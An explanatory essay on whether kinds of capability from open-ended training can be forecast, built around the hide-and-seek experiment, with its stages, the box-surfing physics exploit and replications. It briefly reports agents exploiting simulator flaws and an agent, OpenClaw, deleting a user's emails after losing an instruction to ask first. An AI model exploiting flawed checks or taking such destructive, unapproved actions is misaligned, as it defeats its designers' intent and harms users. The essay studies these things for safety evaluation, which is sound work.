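# Forecasting the Kinds of Capability That Open-Ended Training Produces

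## What is being forecast: kinds of capability and particular strategies

Open-ended training is a family of methods for training AI agents in which new tasks, surroundings or opponents keep arising, so the agents keep facing challenges that nobody specified individually. These agents often find solutions that their designers did not foresee. In an OpenAI experiment, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to move a ramp to a wall and climb over it, although climbing itself earned no reward.

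Whether anyone could have forecast this behaviour depends on how specific the forecast has to be. A *strategy* is a particular way of succeeding in a particular environment, such as moving the ramp to the wall. A *competence* is a broad kind of capability that many strategies share, such as tool use, exploration or experimentation. Someone who would never have thought of moving the ramp might still have expected agents to use movable objects as tools. Such a forecast is useful only if it is made before the behaviour appears and could turn out to be wrong.

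### From a fixed task to a moving one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing its actions, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Because the agent learns which actions are good only by trying them, it must keep choosing between exploitation (collecting reward in ways that already work) and exploration (trying something else in case it works better).

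An agent trained in one environment with fixed rules tends to stop improving once it does about as well as the environment allows. Self-play is the oldest way around this. The agent plays against copies of itself, so every improvement also makes its opponents stronger. A sequence of growing challenges that arises from the training itself is called an autocurriculum. Arthur Samuel worked on self-play in checkers in the 1950s. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, shogi, StarCraft II, Dota, Stratego and Diplomacy among the games in which later self-play systems have matched or beaten people.

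Other methods change the world instead of the opponent. In procedural generation, an algorithm assembles worlds or tasks from a set of building blocks. The task distribution is the range of resulting tasks and how often each kind comes up. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent, trained in a space of 25 billion task variants, with a selection rule that favoured the variants it could learn most from. POET, an evolutionary method, mutates obstacle courses a little at a time, pairs each with an agent, and occasionally moves agents between courses. Some agents end up solving courses that agents trained directly on those courses cannot solve.

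*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) distinguishes open-ended training from ordinary reinforcement learning by how little the designer knows in advance. The designer knows which environments are possible, but the probability that the agent will face each one is unknown or undefined. The agent also has no predefined final objective, so there is no last task after which training is complete. It can still receive rewards along the way. A Go program gets a point for winning, for example, and AdA earned reward within every task.

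### Outcomes, actions and the ground between them

People already forecast the behaviour of agents they do not fully understand. For example, a novice watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster can only guess that each player will choose the move that looks best to a novice. The novice therefore makes the same guess for both players, yet confidently expects Kasparov to win. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes this belief as a prediction that the final position will fall within the class of wins for Kasparov. Although that class is enormous, so is the number of positions that would refute the belief.

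*Vingean uncertainty*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same point more precisely with a thought experiment. An observer assigns a probability to each possible next move of the chess computer Deep Blue, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer's forecasts of each move are the same for both players, but the forecasts of how the game ends are very different, because the observer expects Deep Blue's surprising moves to be good and RandomBlue's to be blunders. Confidence about the outcome therefore comes from knowing what the player selects for, not from adding up forecasts of the moves. In a very simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, anyone who knows perfect play can also predict a perfect player's moves, except when several moves are equally good.

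One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a thermostat has the same property, since anyone can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. The objection is fair. Predicting an outcome takes no special insight into intelligence, only knowledge of what a process drives towards and some reason to think it can get there. The forecast that an agent in training will come to score higher is of this kind, and it is usually right but not very informative.

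Single actions are at the other extreme. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a short proof that nobody can consistently predict the exact decisions of a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts may still beat chance. The proof also does not apply to a forecast such as "it will build barriers", since knowing that much does not enable anyone to build them as well as the system does. Superior intelligence also does not explain why the hide-and-seek agents surprised people, who were far cleverer than the agents. A better explanation, which Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, is that a system that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of a rich domain that they handle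 badly.

Competences fall between outcomes and actions, because a forecast of a competence names a class of means rather than an end or a particular action. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and the visitor can predict the arrival but none of the turns. If the visitor also knows that a river runs between the house and the airport, they can predict that the route will cross a bridge, but not which one. This forecast requires knowing the driver's goal and one fact about the city, and it would fail if there were a ferry that the visitor had not heard of. Similarly, a forecaster who expects tool use or exploration needs to know the agent's reward and some facts about its world, such as which objects move, what is hidden, and what the opponents can do. This forecast might fail if the forecaster overlooked a flaw in the simulator.

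### Open-ended for whom?

Hughes and colleagues' paper contains a formal definition of open-endedness, and it brings out how much hangs on the choice of what to predict. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ An artifact can be a Go policy, an obstacle course, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of an agent at some stage of training). An observer who has seen everything up to time $t$ predicts a later artifact $X_T$ and suffers a loss, which is larger the worse the prediction; write $L_t(T)$ for its expected size. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence meets two conditions. It must be *novel*:

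$$\text{for any } t \text{ and any later } T, \text{ some } T'>T \text{ has } L_t(T') > L_t(T)$$

and it must be *learnable*:

$$L_{t'}(T) < L_t(T) \quad \text{whenever } t<t'<T$$

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at time $t$, every future artifact is followed by a later one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always helps the observer predict a given artifact. A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it lacks learnability, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

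Novelty and learnability both depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows perfect play in Go and compares each new version of AlphaZero, a self-play program, with its own policy. No version would ever be novel to it. For an average human player, learnability fails instead, because the program's style eventually becomes so strange that studying it no longer helps. Strong players are surprised by the new versions but can still learn from them.

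The loss function matters as much. It represents what the observer finds interesting, which need not include every detail of an artifact. Two people might watch the same hide-and-seek agents, one scoring predictions of where each box ends up and the other scoring only predictions of whether the agents block doorways at all. The system may be endlessly novel to the first person and never surprise the second. We therefore can't say whether open-ended training is predictable without specifying which features of the behaviour count.

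Forecasting capabilities instead of strategies may not remove the difficulty. Hughes and colleagues judge AdA to be open-ended for an observer who tries to predict the capabilities of successive checkpoints, because it keeps gaining the ability to solve unfamiliar tasks that demand more complex skills. This judgement holds only for about a month of training, after which novelty levels off. They attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the task space and the limited size of the agent's network. Their "capabilities" also seem to be finer-grained than a competence such as experimentation. An observer who asked only whether the agent experiments at all might stop being surprised much sooner, though the definition alone doesn't establish this.

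Others have since used the definition, among them *ROTATE*, a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates; *ROTATE* (2025) includes an argument that the method satisfies both conditions. A more searching response comes from Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, who object that an agent could produce novel and learnable policies for ever without getting better at anything. They propose to count only the information that reward requires. Their setting is the bandit, a stripped-down form of reinforcement learning in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees a noisy reward. For a level of expected reward $\rho$, the "bit-equivalent" is

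$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A),$$

the least information that a choice of action $A$ must carry about the unknown environment $\theta$ if it is to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended, on this account, if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing in proportion to time. A bandit with a finite number of actions never qualifies, however much there is to learn about it, because picking one action out of 20 takes at most 4.3 bits.

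The proofs concern bandits and do not establish anything about a simulated world with ramps and boxes, but the idea behind them still helps forecasters. If an agent needs information it lacks at the start to reach a high reward, then an agent that reaches that reward must have got the information somehow. This gives forecasters a reason to expect some kind of exploration without having to guess which strategy the agent will use.

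### The price of a wrong guess, in bits

A forecaster can gain by predicting a class, but the gain can be an illusion. One standard way to score a forecast is by its loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. A forecaster who gave it a probability of one half loses 1 bit, one who gave it a quarter loses 2 bits, and one who was certain and right loses none. This loss fits the definition above, which Hughes and colleagues restate in terms of compression: an artifact is more novel the longer the code needed to describe it, given what the observer already knows.

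Suppose that, before training begins, an observer gives probability 0.9 to "hiders will build barriers". The observer can think of 20 possible layouts for a barrier and has no idea which to expect, so each gets $0.9/20 = 0.045$. Training ends, and the hiders have indeed built a barrier in one of the 20 layouts. The losses are

$$-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15 \text{ bits for the class,}\qquad -\log_2 0.045 \approx 4.47 \text{ bits for the layout.}$$

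The gap of 4.32 bits is $\log_2 20$, the added loss from not knowing which of the 20 layouts it would be. If increasingly rich worlds doubled the number of possible layouts every month, the loss on the layout would grow by one bit a month without limit for an observer whose knowledge stayed fixed, while the loss on the class would stay at 0.15 bits. The system would then be novel to this observer under the layout loss but not under the class loss.

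A class is always at least as probable as any of its members, so a forecaster can reduce the loss just by widening the class. The lower figure for the class is therefore no sign of skill. "The hiders will do something" has a loss of 0 bits and is worthless as a forecast. To show skill, a forecast has to be better than what an outsider would have said with less thought.

Imagine an outsider who knows only that hiders can move boxes and earn reward for staying out of sight, and who gives barriers a probability of 0.85. The outsider loses 0.23 bits when barriers appear, and the forecaster's advantage is

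$$\log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.85} \approx 0.08 \text{ bits.}$$

If no barriers had appeared, the forecaster would have scored 0.58 bits worse than the outsider. Even if 0.9 is exactly the right probability, the expected advantage is only about 0.016 bits per forecast, so it would take a very long run of such forecasts to tell skill from luck. Against an outsider who thought barriers unlikely and gave them 0.05, the same forecast of 0.9 would gain 4.17 bits when they appeared. A narrow forecast can also score well if there is a reason for it. An observer with a reason to put 0.3 on the layout that actually appeared would beat the even spread by 2.7 bits.

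Nobody can infer the right baseline from the training set-up, so different outsiders will propose different ones. A forecaster who picks the baseline after seeing the result can make almost any forecast look impressive.

### What makes a forecast of a competence testable

The forecaster therefore has to define the class of capability before seeing the results. Hughes and colleagues set a similar rule for their observers, who must choose the loss function without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts and call it open-ended on the basis of invented ones. The temptation is subtler with competences, because "tool use" can be stretched to include an agent that pushes a box by accident or hides behind a box it never touched, especially by someone who has already seen what the agent did.

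The class being forecast must also exclude some possible outcomes. Belief in Kasparov's skill does this because draws and losses would count against it, but a forecast of exploration does not if any movement would satisfy it.

A forecast also needs to state its conditions. AdA's progress depended on both the richness of its tasks and the size of its network, so "agents will learn to experiment" is hardly a forecast if it mentions neither, because someone can explain away any failure by saying that the agent was too small or its world too plain. The forecast needs a time limit or an amount of training too, because otherwise someone can say that the competence has not appeared yet.

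A forecast that met all these demands might read as follows. In a game where hiders can move boxes and are rewarded for staying out of sight, at least eight out of ten training runs will, within 50 million games, produce hiders that block an opening with a box in more than half of their games. Hiding behind fixed walls does not count. The numbers are invented, but it is easy to see what would prove such a forecast wrong.

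*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) shows the value of this kind of discipline on a narrower problem: grokking, in which a small neural network first memorises its examples and much later suddenly begins to generalise. The experimenters knew in advance which capability they were forecasting, and they used signals from runs already under way. Across 466 training runs, alarms that relied on a single signal failed on runs that only resembled grokking. One family of indicators did very well at first, then failed a preregistered confirmation test. To measure false alarms, the experimenters removed data or changed the architecture so that some networks could not acquire the capability. Research on open-ended agents seldom has so many failures to test against. Its published cases are mostly ones in which something interesting happened, so a forecaster who always predicted that a capability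 would emerge would score well on them.

Few people wrote down forecasts of this quality before training an agent, so judging the record requires deciding what counts as a forecast. A *recorded forecast* is an expectation that researchers held before the result and reported, whether or not it came true. A *reconstructed forecast* is one that somebody could have derived from the set-up but worked out only after the result was known. It can show that the necessary information was available, but not that anyone would have chosen that derivation over the many others equally open to them. Calling behaviour "tool use" after watching it is labelling, and has no predictive content. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also sorts predictions before judging them, and applies its classification scheme to five well-known statements about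 AI, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference onwards.

### Grounds for pessimism, and for hope

Researchers disagree about how much of this forecasting is possible even in principle. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) presents the case for pessimism but does not treat it as conclusive. The starting conditions of an open-ended search are often so remote from its eventual products that tracing the effect of even a small change may be intractable. Agents and environments evolve together, early accidents shape later developments, and features that arose for one purpose end up serving another. The designer's influence is also indirect. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents acquire. Evolution, for example, favoured survival and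 reproduction but produced humans who want sugar and use birth control. A forecaster can read the explicit incentives in the code but cannot examine the agents' own incentives until training has produced them.

Still, Ecoffet and colleagues think that such a search may contain higher-level regularities that act as attractors, states that many different histories lead to. The biological evidence they cite is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in some 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused severe ecological damage and did nothing to solve the problem they were brought in to fix. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest experiments to measure how far outcomes diverge, such as rerunning a search from the same starting point, but offer few firm conclusions.

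Work on cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple rules, gives some support to the hope that kinds of capability can be forecast even when particular strategies cannot. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes that can be predicted in detail only by running them step by step. They found that some of these processes become predictable at a coarser level, where a simpler automaton reproduces the large-scale behaviour. This does not show that "tool use" or "exploration" is the right coarse description for a population of learning agents, and a badly chosen description could be as unpredictable as the detail underneath.

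Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, treat the loss of predictability as a defining risk of open-ended AI. They adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues, under which a novel system will always produce later artifacts to which an observer at any given time assigns less probability. They add that an ordinary reinforcement learner optimises a fixed reward, so people can predict that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour, but open-ended AI offers no such basis for prediction.

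The derivation is sound, but its result depends on the choice of loss. It shows that some artifacts will be improbable under whatever description the observer was scoring, but this doesn't extend to coarser descriptions of the same artifacts. The point about reward applies fully to systems that search for novelty itself, but less to self-play or to AdA, where the task or the opponent changes while each agent still earns reward by a known rule. The paper's main incident is weaker evidence than its definition. An AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. The timing was surely unpredictable, but people could have made the broad forecast that long-running agents will sometimes lose early instructions, and prepared for it.

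Sheth and colleagues' account of safety checks is better supported. They describe a failure in which an observer rates near-future artifacts as acceptably safe, but later ones exceed the threshold of acceptable risk. A single test before deployment cannot rule this out, so they call for evaluation that continues as the system changes.

Even with continuous evaluation, somebody must decide what to look for. A probe task, a hand-made test for one competence that designers keep out of training, takes time to build. Designers need to know how untrained agents score on it, and if they write it after seeing the behaviour, they are likely to write it around that behaviour. In a game of hide-and-seek, for example, evaluators who can forecast only particular strategies will prepare a test with a ramp and a wall, and an agent that has learned to stack boxes instead will fail it and look harmless. A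 sound forecast of tool use would have led them to put several unfamiliar objects in the room. The stakes can be higher than in this example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that managing a possible loss of control over AI systems could require substantial advance preparation, despite the uncertainty.

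## Hide-and-seek: six stages and the two its authors did not expect

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and saw six strategies appear one after another. They had expected only the first four. Researchers seldom report what they expected their agents to do, and even more rarely report that they were wrong, so this experiment is a good place to compare a forecast with its result. The game is also simple enough for an outsider to work out which strategies could be predicted from the rules alone.

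### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One to three hiders face one to three seekers among three to nine boxes and two ramps. There are also walls and rooms that agents can't move, with a layout that is randomized for each game. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them useful for building walls. Each agent is a sphere that can push itself along the floor in any direction and turn, and it can grab or lock an object at the same time. Grabbing attaches the agent to the nearest object within reach, which then moves with it. Locking fixes an object in place until that agent or a teammate unlocks it.

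An agent sees objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view. It also has 30 range sensors that measure the distance to surfaces all around it.

A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. At each of the remaining 144 steps, each hider earns +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker earns the opposite. An agent that leaves an 18-metre square loses 10 points.

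Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers in earlier work on tool use had explicitly rewarded agents for handling tools. Here, using an object is rewarded only through its effect on what the seekers can see.

All the agents train by self-play and share one neural network, though each acts on its own observations. Giving each agent its own network also produced all six stages but took more games.

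### Six stages

Baker and colleagues report how much training had taken place when each new behaviour appeared, except for the last. The figure for that one comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, an article based on interviews with the team.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers pursue, hiders run | from early on |
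| Forts | Hiders wall themselves in with boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and climb in | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | about 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in | about 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every spare box before building | about 458 million |

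Each side's behaviour changes what is worth learning for the other. Once seekers chase competently, a hider who only runs is soon seen again, so a closed room becomes valuable. Hiders have 96 undisturbed steps to make one. Locking the boxes matters as much as placing them, because seekers can drag away a loose box but cannot unlock one the hiders have locked.

When a fort holds, seekers who stay on the ground finish with −144, however well they chase. If a seeker puts a ramp against the wall and sees into the fort 60 steps after the preparation phase ends, the seekers lose 60 points, gain 84 over the remaining steps, and finish with +24. But the score doesn't change until a seeker has fetched the ramp, dragged it to the right place and climbed it, which may be why ramp use took another 75 million games to appear.

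The hiders needed only 10 million games to respond. They already knew how to drag and lock objects, and now they dragged and locked the ramps before building the fort. The seekers could no longer move the ramps, which had been their only tool, but they could still climb them. After another 270 million games, seekers were dragging a loose box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the fort. They needed the ramp because the boxes are too tall to climb directly.

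Hiders counter surfing by locking every box, which is hard because they may have nine boxes and two ramps to deal with in 96 steps. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider. Small teams often ran out of time, which probably explains why the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had found the defence.

Baker and colleagues tracked these stages over three independent training runs, using statistics such as how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each were locked at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the game. Fort building and ramp use changed those statistics markedly. Surfing appeared only as a slight rise in box movement after the preparation phase, so someone monitoring only the statistics could easily have missed it.

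### How a seeker can ride a box

A person standing on a crate cannot glide across a room by gripping the crate and pushing it forwards. The crate pushes back equally hard, so the two forces cancel for the person and crate together. To move, they need to push against something else, such as the floor.

In the hide-and-seek simulator, the action for moving applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. On the floor this shortcut is harmless, because a sphere that slides along looks much like one that walks. On top of a box it matters a great deal. If an agent of mass $m$ grabs a box of mass $M$ beneath it and moves with force $F$, the two accelerate together at

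$$a = \frac{F - f}{m + M},$$

where $f$ is the friction between the box and the floor. In a real room $F$ would be a force between the rider and the crate, and would drop out of the sum. In the simulator it comes from nowhere, so the box moves whenever $F$ is greater than $f$.

Surfing combines this shortcut with two ordinary features of the game. Agents can climb a locked ramp, and they can grab a box while standing on it. Surfing therefore counts as both inventive tool use and an exploit, a way of scoring well that relies on an unintended flaw. A forecaster with separate lists for tool use and exploits would have had to decide in advance where to put such a case.

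### What the researchers expected

Baker and colleagues write that they originally believed ramp defence would be the last stage, and that the two further strategies surprised them. Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted that agents would hide, chase and build forts, that none of the first four strategies surprised them, and that after ramp defence they suspected the program would produce no new ones. Bowen Baker told the magazine that nobody had expected box surfing. OpenAI's post about the work also mentions strategies that the researchers did not know the environment supported.

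All of these statements were made after the result. The expectations still count as a recorded forecast, but nobody published a probability or a deadline beforehand. People tend to remember having foreseen what later happened, so the claim that four stages were unsurprising deserves less weight than the admission that the fifth was a surprise. "Not surprised" is also a weaker claim than "predicted". The magazine says the team predicted forts but does not list ramp use among their predictions.

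In March 2019, some months before the hide-and-seek results came out, Joel Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind published a manifesto arguing that competition and cooperation among agents lead to innovation, because each new behaviour upsets a balance to which the other agents had adapted. This describes the mechanism of the experiment well, but it is far too general to predict the use of ramps rather than anything else, or when the innovations would stop.

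The belief that ramp defence would be the last stage is more specific and could clearly turn out to be wrong, but it wasn't tied to an amount of training. It looked correct for 270 million games, about 70% of all the training before surfing appeared. If the team had stopped at 300 million games, they would have reported a four-stage game and a successful forecast, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt either.

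The second surprise, surf defence, followed from the first, box surfing. Hiders locked the boxes to deny the seekers a tool, as they had already done with the ramps. Anyone who had seen both ramp defence and surfing could have predicted surf defence with some confidence, so the main forecasting failure was missing surfing.

### What the rules gave away

Someone who had read only the rules could have predicted much of what happened. The score depends on whether any seeker has a clear line of sight to any hider. Boxes block sight, and hiders can move them, have a head start in which to arrange them, and can lock them in place, so hiders who learn well will use objects to block the seekers' view. The rules do not determine which method they will use. Hiders might block the doors of an existing room or build a fort in the open, and in versions of the game with less random variation, some carried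 boxes as shields.

The rules also imply that seekers will look for a counter, because every point the hiders gain is one the seekers lose. They determine much of the order too, since defending against ramps is useless until seekers use them, and ramps have little value until something stands in the way. But the rules gave no reason to expect gaps of 75 million, 10 million and 270 million games between stages.

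This forecast was reconstructed after the fact, and it succeeded partly because of the arena's design. The designers put two ramps into an arena where hiders can build walls, so the ramps' use is easy to guess. Forecasting would be harder in a world whose objects nobody had chosen with a use in mind. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, questioned in Quanta Magazine whether even the actual results were surprising, given what self-play had already achieved in Dota and StarCraft. If that was a common view among experts, a prediction of tool use in this arena would have earned little credit over the baseline.

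A simpler version of the arena provides a small test of whether kinds of behaviour are more stable than particular strategies. It has a single room in one corner with one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp, which agents cannot lock. Chasing, forts, ramp use and ramp defence all appeared there too. Because the hiders could not lock the ramp, they defended against it with a different strategy, pulling it into the room with them and then sealing the doors.

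Others have seen the same four stages in near-copies of this arena. The version in *AutoDIME* (2022) is 1.5 times as wide and its games last twice as long, and its hiders also dragged the ramps inside their barricades. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages and describes hiders locking a box in the doorway. These results show that the progression is repeatable, but they are weaker evidence that it is general, because every version keeps the same reward and the same kinds of object.

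Surfing was possible because the force on an agent does not depend on contact with the ground. Anyone could have read this in the code, but surfing did not follow from the rules as a person would describe them, and the designers missed it even though they had written or chosen the code. To predict it, they would have had to ask what this convenient simplification allows when an agent is standing on a box, which was one of a huge number of situations they might have checked.

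A looser forecast, that the agents would exploit some flaw in the simulator, would have been right, and the team had grounds for it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earliest builds had no boundary, and that hiders won by grabbing a wall and backing away with it forever, until the researchers enclosed the arena. With such a forecast, the team might have kept training and watching the games, but they would not have known to look at boxes.

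Forecasting that a capability will appear is easier than forecasting that no others will. A forecaster can do the first by finding one strategy that earns reward and that the agents can discover, but the second requires ruling out every such strategy, including those that depend on details of the code. Surfing is consistent with the forecast that seekers would use objects to get over walls, and refutes only the belief that they had run out of ways to do so.

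### The same arena with a weaker learner

So far the argument has assumed that agents find whatever pays. Baker and colleagues' experiments with scale show how much this assumption carries. Their default model has 1.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. It needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence, which took 34 hours. (The stage-by-stage account implies about 110 million games. The higher figure may mark the point at which the defence had become established.)

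OpenAI then varied the batch size, the amount of experience that the training algorithm averages over before each adjustment to the network. The default is 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each. Runs with larger batches reached ramp defence in much less time. Halving the batch to 32,000 made little difference to the number of games required. At 16,000 and 8,000, the runs did not reach ramp defence in the games allotted to them, though they might have with more.

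Baker and colleagues do not say what caused the failure, but a plausible cause is that success was rare. Suppose one chunk in 10,000 contains a useful new manoeuvre. A batch of 64,000 chunks then holds 6.4 examples on average, and the chance that it holds none is about 1 in 600. A batch of 8,000 holds 0.8 on average, and 45% of such batches hold none. In those batches, only noise and established habits shape the adjustment, and the agents may lose the new manoeuvre before they master it.

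Baker and colleagues also tried restricting the information given to the value function, a second network that predicts how much reward an agent will go on to collect. The training algorithm compares this prediction with what happened to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. By default, the value function receives information about the whole arena, including what is behind walls, while the agents see only what is in view. When it was limited to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps. This is probably because, without information about the inside of a fort or a ramp behind a wall, it is harder to tell a good action from a lucky one.

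Smaller choices mattered too. Reducing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or replacing team locks with individual ones, could greatly increase the number of games required. Fewer stages appeared when the arenas were less varied.

Two laboratories could therefore have used the same rules, objects and rewards, trained with batches of 64,000 and 16,000, and seen different behaviours. We can predict from the environment alone which behaviours would be rewarded, and in what order, but not which of them a given learner will find, or when. A forecast also has to state conditions on the learner, for example "with at least this batch size, this many games, and a value function with access to the full state". Without them, someone who trained at 16,000 might have rejected a sound prediction of ramp defence because their learner was too weak to find it.

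### Curiosity in place of an opponent

Baker and colleagues claim that competition leads to behaviour that people find easier to recognise than other ways of training without a set task. They compared it with intrinsic motivation, in which an agent earns reward for encountering something new. In the simplest form, called count-based exploration, the algorithm counts how often the agent has been in each state of the world. In this experiment the reward for a visit to state $S$ was

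$$r(S) = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}},$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of visits so far. A first visit earns 0.1 and a hundredth earns 0.01.

The outcome depends on what counts as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved boxes a great deal and learned to navigate. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, the agent moved them less. With one to three agents and a state that included everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, movement fell much further, especially for the boxes. Random network distillation, a method designed for such detailed states, did only slightly better.

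The number of possible states makes this unsurprising. The algorithm sorted each measurement into 30 bins, so the position of one box on the floor gives $30^2 = 900$ states. An agent soon uses up the nearby ones and has to push the box somewhere else to earn more rewards for novelty. Adding the box's angle and two components of its velocity gives $30^5$, or 24.3 million, states. An agent can then reach a new state by nudging the box or spinning it on the spot, without moving it far. Once the state includes the agents' own positions, they can earn these rewards without touching a box.

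With some reservations, the comparison suggests that competition makes behaviour easier to forecast than curiosity does. Under a curiosity reward, a forecaster who knows the state description can predict whether agents will move boxes, but not for what purpose, and OpenAI describes the resulting movement as seemingly undirected. An opponent gives agents a purpose for using objects, so at each stage of hide-and-seek a forecaster can ask what would hurt the other side most and look for an object that does it. This reasoning leads to forts, ramps and the removal of ramps, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide which features of the world are interesting.

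The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It measured how far agents and boxes moved, which is a rough stand-in for tool use, and it covered only two methods of rewarding novelty. Baker and colleagues add that competition, unlike count-based exploration, does not require researchers to hand-pick relevant features. Yet they did a fair amount of hand-picking elsewhere when they chose ramps, elongated boxes and team locks.

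Competition also makes long-range forecasts harder. Surfing became worth learning only because hiders had started locking the ramps away, and they did that only because seekers had learned to climb them. A forecaster who is 80% sure of each counterstrategy, given the ones before it, should be only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ sure of five in a row. Competition helps most with predicting the next move and helps less with each later one.

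### Later runs

The fullest replication comes from Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, a paper about a system for training agents on many machines at once. Yi Wu is an author of both papers, so the replication is not entirely independent. Mei and colleagues used the original environment, network and settings, and obtained the first four stages up to five times faster than OpenAI had. They also tried other openly available systems, but none could handle batches large enough to reproduce the results. For a few years, then, most academic groups had no practical way to check even the stages that OpenAI's researchers had found unsurprising. Mei and colleagues also tried an arena twice the size, which nobody had done before. Ramp defence appeared again, but took almost twice as long on the same hardware.

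*AgentGarten* (October 2026), a successor, replaces the blank network with a model already trained on enormous amounts of human material. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Both see only computer-generated images from their own point of view and act by writing short programs. The model's weights stay fixed, but after every round of five games each side reviews what it did and adds written lessons to a "playbook" to consult in later rounds. By round 4 hiders had built a shelter from panels, and by round 10 seekers had carried a ramp to a wall and climbed over. One seeker fell short on its first leap, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

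*AgentGarten* warns against using the ratio between 25 million games and twenty to measure the gain in efficiency. The 2019 agents had to discover that objects can block a view, while the new ones started with ideas about walls, ramps and tools and had to learn to put them into practice. The new agents' training material may even have included descriptions of the OpenAI experiment. The return of shelters and ramps is therefore weak evidence that any capable learner would arrive at them independently. It suggests only that agents which start with human concepts will try the uses of objects that a person would think of, and are to that extent easier to forecast. *AgentGarten* does not list surfing among the behaviours that appeared, but the run was too short for its absence to tell us much.

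After being wrong about ramp defence, Baker and colleagues made another forecast in 2019, which is still open. They said that the space of strategies in this environment is bounded and that agents will probably not get beyond the six they observed. Neither Mei and colleagues' replication nor *AgentGarten* tests this, because neither reports anything past the fourth stage. A proper test would now take much less computing time. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment to run at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. If their steps are equivalent to OpenAI's, simulating the 458 million games that led to surf defence would take about 16 hours at that speed, not counting the time needed to train the network.

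## Hide-and-seek with changed rules, and tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues also ran hide-and-seek with other arenas, rewards and starting positions, and reported the results in their paper's appendices. These variants test forecasts better than the main game does, because anyone who knows the main game can make a prediction about a variant before seeing its result. The prediction can be about a strategy, such as building a fort, or about the broader tendency to use objects as tools. The researchers' own expectation about one variant was wrong.

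### Fewer walls, fewer stages

The main game, which generates a new arrangement of walls and rooms each time, produced all six stages. Baker and colleagues then made the arenas less varied by removing the walls and, in some versions, also fixing features such as the boxes' shapes or starting positions. These versions produced either four stages or only two. In some of them, the hiders never settled on building forts and instead ran away carrying boxes as movable shields.

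The shields may explain why the later stages did not appear. A ramp helps seekers only if a barrier stays still long enough for them to climb it. If hiders keep moving behind a box, seekers gain little from ramps, and the later stages never start. A forecaster who expected hiders to put boxes between themselves and the seekers would have been right with or without walls, but one who expected forts would have been right only in some versions.

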